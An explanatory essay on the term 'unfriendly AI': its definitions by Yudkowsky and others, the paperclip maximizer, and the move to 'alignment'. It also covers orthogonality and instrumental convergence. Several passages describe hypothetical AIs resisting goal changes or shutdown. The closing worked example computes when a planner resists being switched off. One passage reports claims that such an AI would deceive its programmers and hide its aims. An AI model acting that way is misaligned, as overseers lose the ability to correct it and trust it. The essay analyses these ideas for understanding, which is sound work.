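# Unfriendly AI: what the term means, why it was introduced, and whether it is vague or a fundraising device

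## What does "unfriendly AI" mean?

Unfriendly AI is a term for a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals would lead it to do great harm to humanity, whether or not it is hostile. It came into use in the early 2000s as the opposite of "Friendly AI", the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed to benefit humans and not harm them. Some authors write "unFriendly AI" or shorten the term to UFAI. Most researchers now speak of "misaligned" AI, meaning that its goals don't match what people intend or value. Critics have complained that the older term is too vague to use, and that it served to raise money. Judging either complaint requires knowing what the term meant, but the people who used it defined it in at least three ways, which classify some fairly simple cases differently.

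In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that solicited donations. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In its early years, the staff meant to build a Friendly AI themselves and to persuade other AI projects to adopt the same aim. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the idea at near book length and is the source of most of the vocabulary.

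### Goals, AGI and superintelligence

A system has a "goal" in this sense if its behaviour pushes the world toward a particular state, and no feeling is required. Yudkowsky started with the example of a thermostat, which turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heat at 72, and so steers the house toward 73. A mind has a picture of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, predicts where each available action would lead, and takes the action that leads to the desired state. Yudkowsky called goals that are ends in themselves supergoals, while other goals are only means. For example, someone who needs a wet sponge puts a dry one in water only to make it wet. An AI could likewise do harm as a step toward an end that has nothing to do with harm.

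Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it was not an AGI because it could only play chess. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in practically every field. Yudkowsky distinguished weak superintelligence, which thinks like a human but enormously faster, from strong superintelligence, whose advantage over humans resembles that of humans over chimpanzees or dogs. He expected that an AI able to improve itself would become superintelligent very quickly, perhaps within days or hours. This is why discussions of unfriendly AI so often assume a machine with near-total power over the world.

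### The capital F

The capital F in "Friendly" marks a technical sense of the word. According to *Friendly artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate, good company or sentient. Yudkowsky similarly said in 2001 that he meant the word to imply only outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, not a copy of the human instincts for friendship. An AI with a warm manner may therefore be unFriendly.

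In the autumn of 2009, the volunteer editors of the wiki at LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded that year, argued over whether to write "unFriendly" throughout. Vladimir Nesov thought the odd capital was a little too much. Another editor, signing as Wedrifid, replied that readers would take the lower-case word in its dictionary sense and worry about bad-tempered machines, the kind of error that could lead to human extinction. Zack M. Davis, who had raised the matter, then reported that Yudkowsky favoured the capital F. The editors never quite settled the question, and the resulting entry has "Unfriendly" in its title and "unFriendly" further down.

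### Three definitions

In 2001, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by behaviour, as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. An unFriendly action is one that violates this. The document's FAQ describes an unfriendly AI more bluntly as "An AI that starts killing people." His clear cases were film villains, the "agents" of *The Matrix* and Skynet in *Terminator 2*. He allowed for exceptions, comparable to a doctor giving a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it. In other cases he relied on common judgement, and people have disputed whose judgement counts ever since.

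His glossary, however, defines an unFriendly AI as one that its makers did not design on Friendly AI principles, or one that has broken down so badly that it no longer has Friendly goals. By that definition, an AI that someone built carelessly is unFriendly even if it has so far hurt nobody, though it would pass a test based on behaviour. Contributors to LessWrong ran into this gap in 2010, when one of them imagined an AI that starts by tossing a coin. On heads it destroys humanity, on tails it solves a mathematical conjecture, and either way it then destroys itself. If results decide the matter, an AI that lands on tails was Friendly all along, which the contributor thought silly. Nesov answered that one judges the system by what one expects it to do, not by what it turned out to do. That seems right, and it is the best way to read the 2001 definition too. "Behaviour" has to mean what the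 AI would do across the situations it might meet, and its record so far is only evidence of that.

The wiki page *Unfriendly Artificial Intelligence*, by Nesov and Dixon-Luinenburg, defines the term by an AI's power and goals rather than its behaviour. An unfriendly AI is an AGI that could cause great harm to humanity and has goals that make it useful for the AI to do so. Both conditions are required, so a spiteful program with no power doesn't qualify, and neither does a powerful one that would gain nothing by hurting people. An earlier draft in the LessWrong edit history described the AI's goals as "opposed" to humanity's. An editor replaced that with the wording about usefulness and added that the goals need not be antagonistic. The editors also softened the claim that almost any powerful AGI would be lethal unless its programmers had explicitly made it benevolent. They had stated this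 as fact, but later wrote that there were "strong reasons to expect" it.

Yudkowsky's undated entry *Friendly AI*, which looks back on the term as an old one, gives a third definition. It defines a Friendly AI as an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealized version of humane values. One candidate for that ideal is "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. An unfriendly AI is one "specifically not targeting humane objectives". Yudkowsky adds that some things are neither, such as a rock or a Genie (an AI that carries out commands) that considers only short-term objectives.

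The word "specifically" matters in that sentence, because a rock does not target humane objectives either. A rock is not an unfriendly AI because it targets nothing, and the Genie is not one because its aims do not extend far enough into the future. So an unfriendly AI in this sense must have long-term aims of its own that are something other than humane. GreaterWrong's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, a fuller copy of the wiki's entry, adds to the middle category AIs too weak to count as superintelligences, "Oracle" AIs that might safely answer questions, and "proto-Friendly" AIs that are dangerous now but on their way to becoming Friendly.

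### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example of an unfriendly AI is a machine whose only goal is paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Specifically, it maximizes the expected value of t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …, where each t is the number of seconds that one paperclip lasts, with one term for every paperclip in the lifetime of the universe. It would not change its own goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. It would seek matter and energy, which human bodies contain.

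Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives an early published version of the paperclip example, in which a superintelligence turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example illustrates the definitions well because the machine is plainly not hostile, though whether a powerful AI would act this way is a separate question. According to GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build an AI to maximize them and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they carry no emotional weight.

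The example has also misled people. Many readers took it as a warning to be careful what you ask for, in which a factory owner orders an AI to make paperclips and gets far too many. According to GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose makers gave it an entirely different goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to a human, such as filling space with tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips. The word "squiggle" in the example's new name is meant to avoid suggesting a factory. Researchers today call the mistaken order a failure of "outer alignment" and the unintended internal goal a failure of "inner alignment". This difference does not affect the definition of unfriendly AI, since none of its three versions depends on how the AI came by its goal.

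### Good goals that fail

An AI with the right goals can also do harm. Yudkowsky called this a "failure of Friendliness", a mistake that causes an otherwise Friendly AI to take one or more unFriendly actions. The cause might be an error in how its goals were stated or a wrong belief about the world, and the AI may or may not recover. A failure turns a Friendly AI into an unfriendly one only if it is *catastrophic*, meaning that it makes the AI stop wanting to be Friendly or disables the mechanisms it would have used to notice and repair the error.

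The mild case is what he called a non-malicious mistake, in which an AI has sound goals but carries them out badly. His example is an AI that drops a refrigerator out of a third-story window. To avoid hitting someone, it has to know that heavy things fall and can injure people, and it has to recognize that this action requires more thought about consequences than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI that gets this wrong still has the goal of not hurting people, so it will trace the error and correct it, which is why he called such a mistake "literally anti-catastrophic". He wavered over whether it counts as a failure of Friendliness. He classified it as one, but then wrote that one should expect a hundred innocent mistakes before the first failure of Friendliness. He also described how the mild case could become the severe one. A young AI that rewrites its own code could make an innocent error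 that wrecks its goals, and if nobody notices, by the time the AI could have found the error itself, it would be clever enough to conceal it.

Much therefore depends on whether the AI accepts correction. A short article from the same period, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes an AI whose fixed and final goal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides on red, the AI resists the change because it predicts that a version of itself with the new goal would paint fewer cars green. If it had treated its goal as a best guess about what its makers wanted, it would have taken the new instruction as better information.

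### The definitions applied to cases

The table applies the three definitions to six cases. Some of the verdicts are explicit in the sources. Yudkowsky classed Skynet as unFriendly in 2001 and discussed the paperclip maximizer and the rock in his later entry, and the wiki's editors also named the paperclip maximizer. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Case | By behaviour (2001) | By power and goals (the wiki) | By aim (the later entry) |
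|---|---|---|---|
| Film villain such as Skynet | Unfriendly | Unfriendly | Unfriendly |
| Paperclip maximizer, once powerful | Unfriendly | Unfriendly | Unfriendly |
| AI faithfully serving one tyrant | Unfriendly | Unfriendly if it is an AGI and his plans call for great harm | Unfriendly if it pursues his long-range aims; neither if it only carries out orders one at a time |
| Question-answering system with short-term goals | Not unfriendly, so long as its answers do no harm | Not unfriendly | Neither |
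| Buggy traffic controller | Its crashes are unfriendly acts; the AI itself is not unfriendly unless it stops trying to prevent them | Not unfriendly | Not unfriendly, since it aims at fewer accidents |
| Rock | Outside the definition, since it makes no plans | Not unfriendly | Neither |

Taken literally, the blunt 2001 phrase "an AI that starts killing people" covers a faulty traffic controller that sends cars into each other, but Yudkowsky's considered view does not. One of his own examples is a traffic controller whose Friendly course is whatever in fact minimizes accidents, and a controller that tries to do that and fails has made a non-malicious mistake. The wiki's definition also excludes the faulty controller, because the crashes serve no goal of the controller's and a traffic system lacks the power to do great harm to humanity as a whole.

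The question-answering system in the table is harmless because it is "short-term". Yudkowsky discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, at that time a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone. He recalled hearing the story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Like the system in the table, this AI only has to answer a question, but nothing limits how long it may work or what it may use. It would be unfriendly on all three definitions.

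An AI that does exactly what a tyrant intends is hard to classify, because it has no strange goals and makes no mistakes. It is unfriendly on the 2001 account. Yudkowsky considered an AI exercising power in the pattern of a human dictatorship "definitely unFriendly", and he wanted a Friendly AI to refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from a stranger. Bostrom also worried that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve a select group instead of humanity in general. The later entry is harder to apply to this case. One man's ambitions are hardly an idealized version of humane values, but an AI that only obeys his orders as they come looks much like the short-term Genie, which Yudkowsky classed as neither Friendly nor unfriendly, even though a dictator could do enormous damage with one.

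The definitions also disagree about a paperclip maximizer that is still weak and cooperates with its makers because, for now, cooperation yields the most paperclips. Its record would make it look friendly. On a strict reading, the wiki's definition doesn't count it as unfriendly either, because it cannot yet do great harm. The later entry defines unfriendliness by aim, so it counts the AI as unfriendly from the start, though an aim is harder to observe from outside than a record or a capability. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in 2001, when he recommended that designers assume, among other pessimistic things, that they might be unable to read the AI's thinking and that it would probably succeed in hiding unFriendly thoughts if it tried.

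## Who introduced the term, why, and what replaced it?

Yudkowsky gave "Friendly" and "unFriendly" their technical sense in 2000 and 2001, first in arguments on a mailing list and then in two texts for the Singularity Institute. Others had already worried about machines that cause harm without intending to. In late 2014 his institute dropped both words in favour of "aligned".

### Before the word

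In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better make sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could also design better machines than any human could, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which each machine built a better successor. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He warned against picturing it as a fast human, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

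*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, places Good and Vinge in the period when the subject moved from fiction to scientists who study technological trends. It also lists Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who proposed in 2000 that humanity give up its most dangerous new technologies. None of the three coined a lasting name for the kind of machine they feared.

### The mailing list, 2000

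The Extropians were enthusiasts for life extension, nanotechnology and other ways to overcome human limits, and they argued by email. On 7 September 2000, in a thread titled *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, a reader named Jon Reeves suggested that the better question was why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. He asked what motive it could have, since exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take even a superintelligence much time and energy. "None," Yudkowsky replied. The possibility under discussion was that the machine would "perceive no particular difference between humans and other pieces of matter" and would "use us for spare parts".

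Reeves used the word in its ordinary sense, in which an unfriendly person wants to harm you. Yudkowsky kept the word but dropped the implication of intent, and people have misread it ever since. His reply also doesn't address Reeves's point about cost, which applies to an indifferent machine as much as to a hostile one. He was assuming an AI so powerful that the cost would be trivial.

Reeves had also suggested that most thinking beings value diversity, so an AI might too. Yudkowsky answered that "most" could only mean most humans, and that the claim was probably false even of them. He asked how a liking for diversity would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". He applied the same reasoning to friendliness, saying that if an AI had the goal of being friendly to humans, that would be because "the programming team put it there".

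By October the list had a thread on "friendly AI" research. Someone mentioned that Marvin Minsky had heard Yudkowsky speak on the subject at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit. Yudkowsky reported that Minsky worried an AI asked to settle the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky thought this an elementary stage of the problem and said of Minsky that he had "written him off", though he used nearly the same example himself the following year. In the same message he described a disagreement with Ben Goertzel of the AI company Webmind, who expected a Friendly AI to become smarter slowly, inside an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to convince Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely or to get him to agree that designers should prepare for one.

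The next day the writer Damien Broderick predicted that mainstream AI researchers would find the work premature, as if designers of horse-drawn buggies were making sure the windshield could survive the sound barrier. Broderick did not share this view, and Yudkowsky replied with a joke, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..." Though not an argument, the joke shows where the two sides disagreed. People who have to make every improvement to a machine themselves can add safety features when they need them, but they may not get the chance if the machine improves itself.

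### The 2001 texts

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was working on what he had planned as a "small subpaper" of a longer work about building AI. When he announced the first version on 18 April 2001, it had taken eight months and run to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of everything else in the parent paper. *Wired* covered it the next day in McCullagh's *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001), which opens with Yudkowsky and his "undeniably unusual pursuit". Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh that he liked the headline but found too much in the article about his life and nothing about what the theory proposed. He thought one line explaining that nobody would force the AI to be friendly, because it would want to be, might have caught readers' interest. In the extracts that McCullagh and Yudkowsky (2001) agreed to circulate, he also complained that people were angry at the institute for having written no code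 when it was begging for the money to start.

The short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* appeared on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website on 3 May, and version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June. Together they give most of the reasons for having a special term.

One reason was to get rid of the Hollywood picture of AI. According to *What is Friendly AI?*, films are wrong about good AIs as well as bad ones, because they assume that a machine comes with a human nature that has to be restrained. This suits storytellers, since the restraint can fail and supply the plot. But complicated traits such as resentment took millions of years to evolve in humans and won't appear in source code by themselves. Yudkowsky compares designing elaborate restraints for a machine that isn't resisting them to charging at a door you think is locked and finding it ajar.

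Yudkowsky (2006) later cited experimental evidence in a draft chapter on AI risk. He described a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Other subjects heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake somewhat less often. People evidently imagine a machine as a person even when they know better. The study dealt with location and attention, though, so it is only indirect evidence that people would also misjudge a machine's goals.

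"Unfriendly" was an odd choice of word because it describes a person's attitude, and the 2001 texts explain it by pointing to *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, films that readers were supposed to forget. In the film guide at the back of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky praises *The Matrix* as an excellent movie with unrealistic AIs. He also says the enemy machines in the *Terminator* films lack the personality to count as Evil Hollywood AIs, though an early chapter uses Skynet as an example of one. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him for his favourite AI film. He answered that "AI in film is universally awful" and made a partial exception for *Ex Machina*.

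The other half of the case was that safety is a matter of design, because programmers would be building an AI's nature rather than subduing an existing one. Yudkowsky divided this task into what he called content, acquisition and structure. Content is what the AI should decide in a given case, such as whether to grant a request. Acquisition is the ability to learn this, and structure is whatever makes the AI want to learn it. He thought people wasted their time arguing about content. Programmers are almost certain to get some of it wrong, so the AI must be both able and willing to take correction.

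Yudkowsky modeled this on ordinary factual learning. If a programmer tells an AI that the sky is blue, and the next day that it is purple at night, the AI should update its belief. He wanted goals to work the same way, unlike those of the AI that insisted on green cars. He did not want to lock them in place, because an AI that can rewrite itself will get past any lock sooner or later. He compared this to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not want to because people would have been hurt.

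This explains why he wanted a word for a kind of mind instead of a list of rules. It also shows how much the programme depended on designers being able to give an AI goals written in a form they understood.

### Why start early?

In 2001 no AI was capable of threatening anyone, and the Singularity Institute had to explain why its work was not a waste of time. *What is Friendly AI?* argues, in a section titled "Today, Not tomorrow", that a forecaster who predicts AI in thirty years is being cautious, but that someone responsible for safety should plan for it in five, as a bridge engineer plans for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects. The institute believed that true AI was possible within ten years, and admitted that this was not a conservative estimate. The paper also argues that some design features would be easy to include at the start and hard to add later. Its example is the Y2K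 bug, which arose because early programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits.

Yudkowsky also argued that people should prepare for scenarios according to what is at stake as well as how likely they are. An AI that runs a city's traffic is responsible for a few million lives, he wrote, while one with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1 percent chance of the second case should therefore weigh as much as the certainty of the first, though he added that he did not strictly believe in such arithmetic.

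His most interesting argument was that more computing power would make it easier to build an AI but not to make it Friendly. Nobody knew how clever a researcher had to be to build an AI, but the requirement would fall as faster computers allowed cruder methods to work. Friendliness would still depend on understanding. He thought that in 2001 anybody brilliant enough to build an AI was probably brilliant enough to make it Friendly as well. Waiting would make the problem worse, because this would become less true with each year of faster chips, until people could build an AI without any idea of how to make it safe, and perhaps eventually by accident.

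For the same reason, he opposed Joy's proposal to give up the technology. He thought humanity could relinquish AI only if it could act as one, and that a ban would hand the lead to whichever country or group ignored it. He also expected regulation to go wrong, since legislators would demand the unbreakable rules that he thought useless. He therefore wanted to help the right project get there first, and he named support for the Singularity Institute as one of the most effective ways to do so. The theory and the appeal for support appear in the same document, which any account of the institute's motives has to address.

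### A small job becomes a very hard one

In 2001 the problem looked more manageable to Yudkowsky than his later warnings would suggest. He estimated that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. He hoped to look back one day and say that "we won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin".

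The estimate covered only labour, and he allowed that Friendly AI might take great depth of understanding. The estimate would no longer hold if computing power became so plentiful that people could breed AIs by trial and selection instead of designing them. Friendliness would then take up most of the effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. Humanity might survive that with ten leading projects, he wrote, "but not a hundred". He did not claim that success was probable. He told McCullagh that he expected the government to interfere, and that he was doing what offered the best chance.

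In 2006, Yudkowsky began circulating a draft of *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, which appeared in 2008 as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to the new text. In the draft, he remarked that there were no major existing works on the subject to cite, a harsh judgment of his own nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI*.

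Yudkowsky now saw the main danger as people concluding too early that they understand AI. He imagined researchers who combine working algorithms without understanding the resulting system, and end up with an intelligent program that they vaguely expect to be friendly. He argued that ignorance is not deadly as long as the researchers recognize it, and that disaster comes from falsely believing the AI will be friendly. He compared them with alchemists, who could not say why a recipe should turn lead into gold and not gold into lead, whereas a bridge engineer knows why the bridge will hold. The chapter also repeats his 2000 answer to Reeves that an AI that neither hates nor loves you can still find a use for your atoms.

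Yudkowsky had also come to doubt that a sudden influx of money would help. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI tomorrow, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the likely product would be "anti-science", a mess of false solutions. He cited the rule of thumb that nobody does outstanding work in a field with less than ten years of effort. Even Mozart, who began composing symphonies as a small child, took another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. Anyone who was going to solve the problem would therefore have to start training full-time years before they were urgently needed. He still wanted considerably more funding for the subject, but as multi-year grants for gifted young scientists who had become interested on their own.

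He had not lost the optimism of 2001, and the chapter ends with the hope that "maybe then we can win". But he no longer described Friendliness as a modest addition to the work of building an AI. *Timeline of AI safety* similarly describes the institute's mission as evolving between 2000 and 2012 from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

### How the word spread

The vocabulary spread partly through people sympathetic to the project. Goertzel, though he disagreed about speed, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler also endorsed it. Bostrom's catalogue of existential risks ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" as the fourth most likely of eleven kinds of sudden extinction, and Yudkowsky placed most forms of unFriendly AI in that category.

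Academic recognition came mainly after the 2008 chapter. In the third edition (2009) of the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig relayed Yudkowsky's advice that designers should build in friendliness from the start, and should allow for flaws in their own design and for a machine that goes on learning. A 2012 Springer volume on the singularity included a chapter by Yudkowsky titled *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with the same warning against assuming too early that we understand AI. Others began to use the words in ways that had little to do with what Yudkowsky meant. According to an archived version of Wikipedia's entry, the scientist Alex Wissner-Gross suggested that AIs that try to keep as many future options open as possible might count as friendly if they plan far enough ahead and unfriendly if they do not.

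### The change to "alignment"

MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to a MIRI insider's account in the LessWrong discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The agenda came out in December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

It is less clear who proposed the word. The insider remembered that Russell had suggested it to MIRI earlier in 2014, but another contributor to the discussion later asked Russell at a public event and reported that he denied coining the name. A commenter in a separate thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the term to "the value alignment problem" in an essay that Russell published in November 2014, and finds "value alignment" as early as 2002, in a little-cited conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter. These accounts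 can be reconciled, since Russell could have recommended a phrase that he did not think of as his invention, or he may have meant only that he had not named the field. The dated drafts are better evidence than anyone's memory, and they rule out the claim in the second thread that MIRI's side took up the word only in 2015.

The recorded reasons are more about why "alignment" beat its rivals than about what was wrong with "Friendly". By 2014 the subject was becoming a proper research field, and both MIRI and Russell wanted a new name for it. Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem", because it suggests a struggle with a machine already set on going the wrong way, as in Hollywood films. MIRI shortened Russell's phrase, "value alignment", because, the insider explained, people might take it to mean only the problem of teaching an AI human values, which MIRI saw as one part of a larger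 problem. The phrase could also suggest that humans and machines each have values that need reconciling, whereas Yudkowsky used "values" for what humanity truly prefers. Nobody in these discussions mentions the awkward capital F or the risk that readers would think of bad-tempered robots, but a group seeking academic respect was probably glad to lose both.

"Misaligned" keeps the most important idea in "unFriendly", that an AI may be dangerous without bearing anyone ill will, and expresses it less awkwardly. People also use the word for things without intentions, such as car wheels. But "Friendly" meant friendly to humanity, whereas "aligned" doesn't specify with whom, and MIRI's definition changed. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals and so was "aligned with human interests". By its next agenda, in July 2016, the word was shorthand for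 alignment with the interests of the operators. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned in the 2016 sense, although Yudkowsky would have called it unFriendly in 2001.

The newer word, "misaligned", also covers smaller problems. Yudkowsky reserved his terms for systems able to make real plans in pursuit of goals, and "unfriendly AI" was meant to describe a threat to everyone. Researchers can call a chatbot misaligned because it flatters its users. That makes the word much easier to use in a laboratory, but a finding of "misalignment" need not be evidence of an unfriendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense.

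Russell and MIRI also meant different things by "alignment". Russell meant giving machines good goals that defer to human wishes. MIRI meant achieving good outcomes by any method, including limiting an AI's abilities and monitoring it closely. Paul Christiano, another early researcher in the field, used the word more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants.

### Growing pessimism

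MIRI narrowed its use of "aligned" out of pessimism rather than for clarity. By then, AI was succeeding through deep learning, in which a training process adjusts millions of numbers and nobody writes down the system's goals. Such systems were far harder to analyse and steer than the designed minds Yudkowsky had expected in 2001, and they were improving too fast for anyone to work out humanity's idealized values first. So MIRI turned to a more modest sample problem, which was getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cell without causing anything strange or destructive along the way. This requires no moral philosophy, but MIRI still did not know how to do it.

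His argument about computing power has held up better than his estimate of the effort. He had expected Friendliness to become the larger part of the job if crude methods with enormous computing power worked, and they did. In 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, a position close to the relinquishment he had dismissed as impossible in 2001.

### Who still says "unfriendly AI"?

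"Alignment" took over gradually. According to the comment in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, it caught on in 2018, with Rohin Shah's newsletter on the subject and the opening of the Alignment Forum. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the word, while Russell moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the problem of control". But in the same thread, a lecturer at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because students new to the subject understood it at once.

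An undated glossary, *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, describes "Friendly AI" as a term from MIRI's early work that "is no longer used". But in 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky still debated "Unfriendly AI" under that name on the economics site Econlib. Caplan found it plausible that some AIs would be "un-nice", but only because governments would build them that way on purpose, and he thought them no more frightening than un-nice governments. In his reply, Yudkowsky retreated from the ten-year forecast of 2001, saying that nobody, himself included, had good knowledge of when AGI would arrive.

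In 2025 and 2026, the term "unfriendly AI" appears mainly in LessWrong and Alignment Forum wiki entries that have kept the name, and in writing about the institute's early years. Researchers discussing the same danger generally write "misaligned AI", or "misaligned superintelligence" when they need to make clear that they don't mean a chatbot.

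## Why would an AI that nobody made hostile be dangerous?

In his 2016 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky summarized the case for worrying about unfriendly AI in four statements and asked which Caplan denied. The first is that intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. The second is that AIs with very different goals would want many of the same things, including resources. The third is that AI might gain ability very fast, end up far ahead of humans, or both. The fourth, the conclusion, is that unfriendly AI is a critical problem, because an AGI would by default do things people regard as harmful and would have ways to become powerful. Caplan agreed with the second statement and with the part of the first about niceness, but rejected the third and fourth.

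The three statements have different kinds of support. The first rests on a philosophical claim about what reasoning is. The second is a claim about rational choice, and people have tried to prove parts of it mathematically. The third is a forecast. The conclusion depends on how likely all this is, not only on whether it is possible, and most of the disagreement is about the likelihood.

### Can intelligence serve any goal?

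Bostrom calls the first claim the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Intelligence, in this sense, is skill at finding means to an end. A route planner that can find the quickest way to a hospital can also find the quickest way to a bank that its user means to rob. Yudkowsky's version also denies moral internalism, the view that truly recognizing an act as wrong is enough to give anyone some motive not to do it. If internalism were true, a machine clever enough to work out ethics would have some motive to act ethically.

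This argument is about which goals an AI could have, not which goals AIs will actually have. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow raised the natural objection that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires a mind could have. He set the objection aside for the sake of argument, but it matters because people often treat "an AI could want anything" as if it meant "an AI's goals will be a random pick".

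Some writers reject the thesis itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for organisms, but the values are the organism's own, and they need not include what is good for humans.

A more recent objection is that AIs now understand what people mean. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he considered far from the best available. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects an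 AI to follow orders too literally. It is a weaker answer to the orthogonality thesis, which is about what an AI cares about rather than what it understands, because an AI could understand honesty, as a confidence trickster does, without valuing it.

### Why would different goals lead to the same means?

The second statement is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Its best-known proponents are Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Yudkowsky's longer list for Caplan added that a paperclip maximizer would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, hide its real thoughts,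 and give no sign of its aims until it was nearly certain of winning.

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory and always chooses the action with the highest expected number of clips, meaning the sum of each possible number times its probability. Its owners decide to switch it off. If it accepts, the old machines will make 1 million clips without it. If it resists and succeeds, it will make 10 million. If it resists and fails, the owners will scrap the factory, leaving no clips. It estimates a 20 percent chance of success, so resisting has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 million + 0.8 × 0 = 2 million clips, compared with 1 million for accepting. It therefore resists, even though it has no fear of death or grudge against the owners.

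In general, let *A* be the number of clips if the planner accepts, *S* the number if it resists and succeeds, *F* the number if it resists and fails, and *p* the chance that resistance succeeds. If *S* is greater than *F*, the planner resists whenever *p* is greater than (*A* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). In this example, the threshold is one in ten. The figures are invented, and the table shows how changing them affects the result.

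| What changes | Accepting is worth (million clips) | Resisting is worth (million clips) | The planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting figures) | 1 | 2 | Resists |
| The chance of success is 5 percent | 1 | 0.5 | Accepts |
| A failed attempt costs nothing, since the old machines still make their million, and the chance of success is only 1 percent | 1 | 1.09 | Resists |
| Success would bring 10 billion clips, and the chance of it is only 0.1 percent | 1 | 10 | Resists |
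| The planner wants 1 million clips and no more | 1 | 0.2 | Accepts |
| The owners are replacing it with a better planner, which will make 10 million | 10 | 2 | Accepts |
| It dislikes defying its owners as much as it would dislike losing 5 million clips | 1 | −3 | Accepts |

The planner places no value on survival itself in any row. It resists only when staying switched on gets it more clips, and it would let a better planner replace it. The third row shows that an agent that loses nothing by trying will try even when its chances are tiny. The fourth shows that a goal without an upper limit can make trying worthwhile even when success is very unlikely. A limited goal is safer, but the planner may still resist. If the old machines had only a 90 percent chance of reaching the million and the planner had a 95 percent chance of resisting and reaching it, the planner would resist.

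The last row is the most important, because the planner need not care about clips alone. If it also dislikes defying people strongly enough, it switches off on request, even though it is just as intelligent and wants paperclips just as much. So the example shows that a single-minded agent has a reason to resist being switched off under some fairly ordinary conditions, but not whether real AIs would be single-minded.

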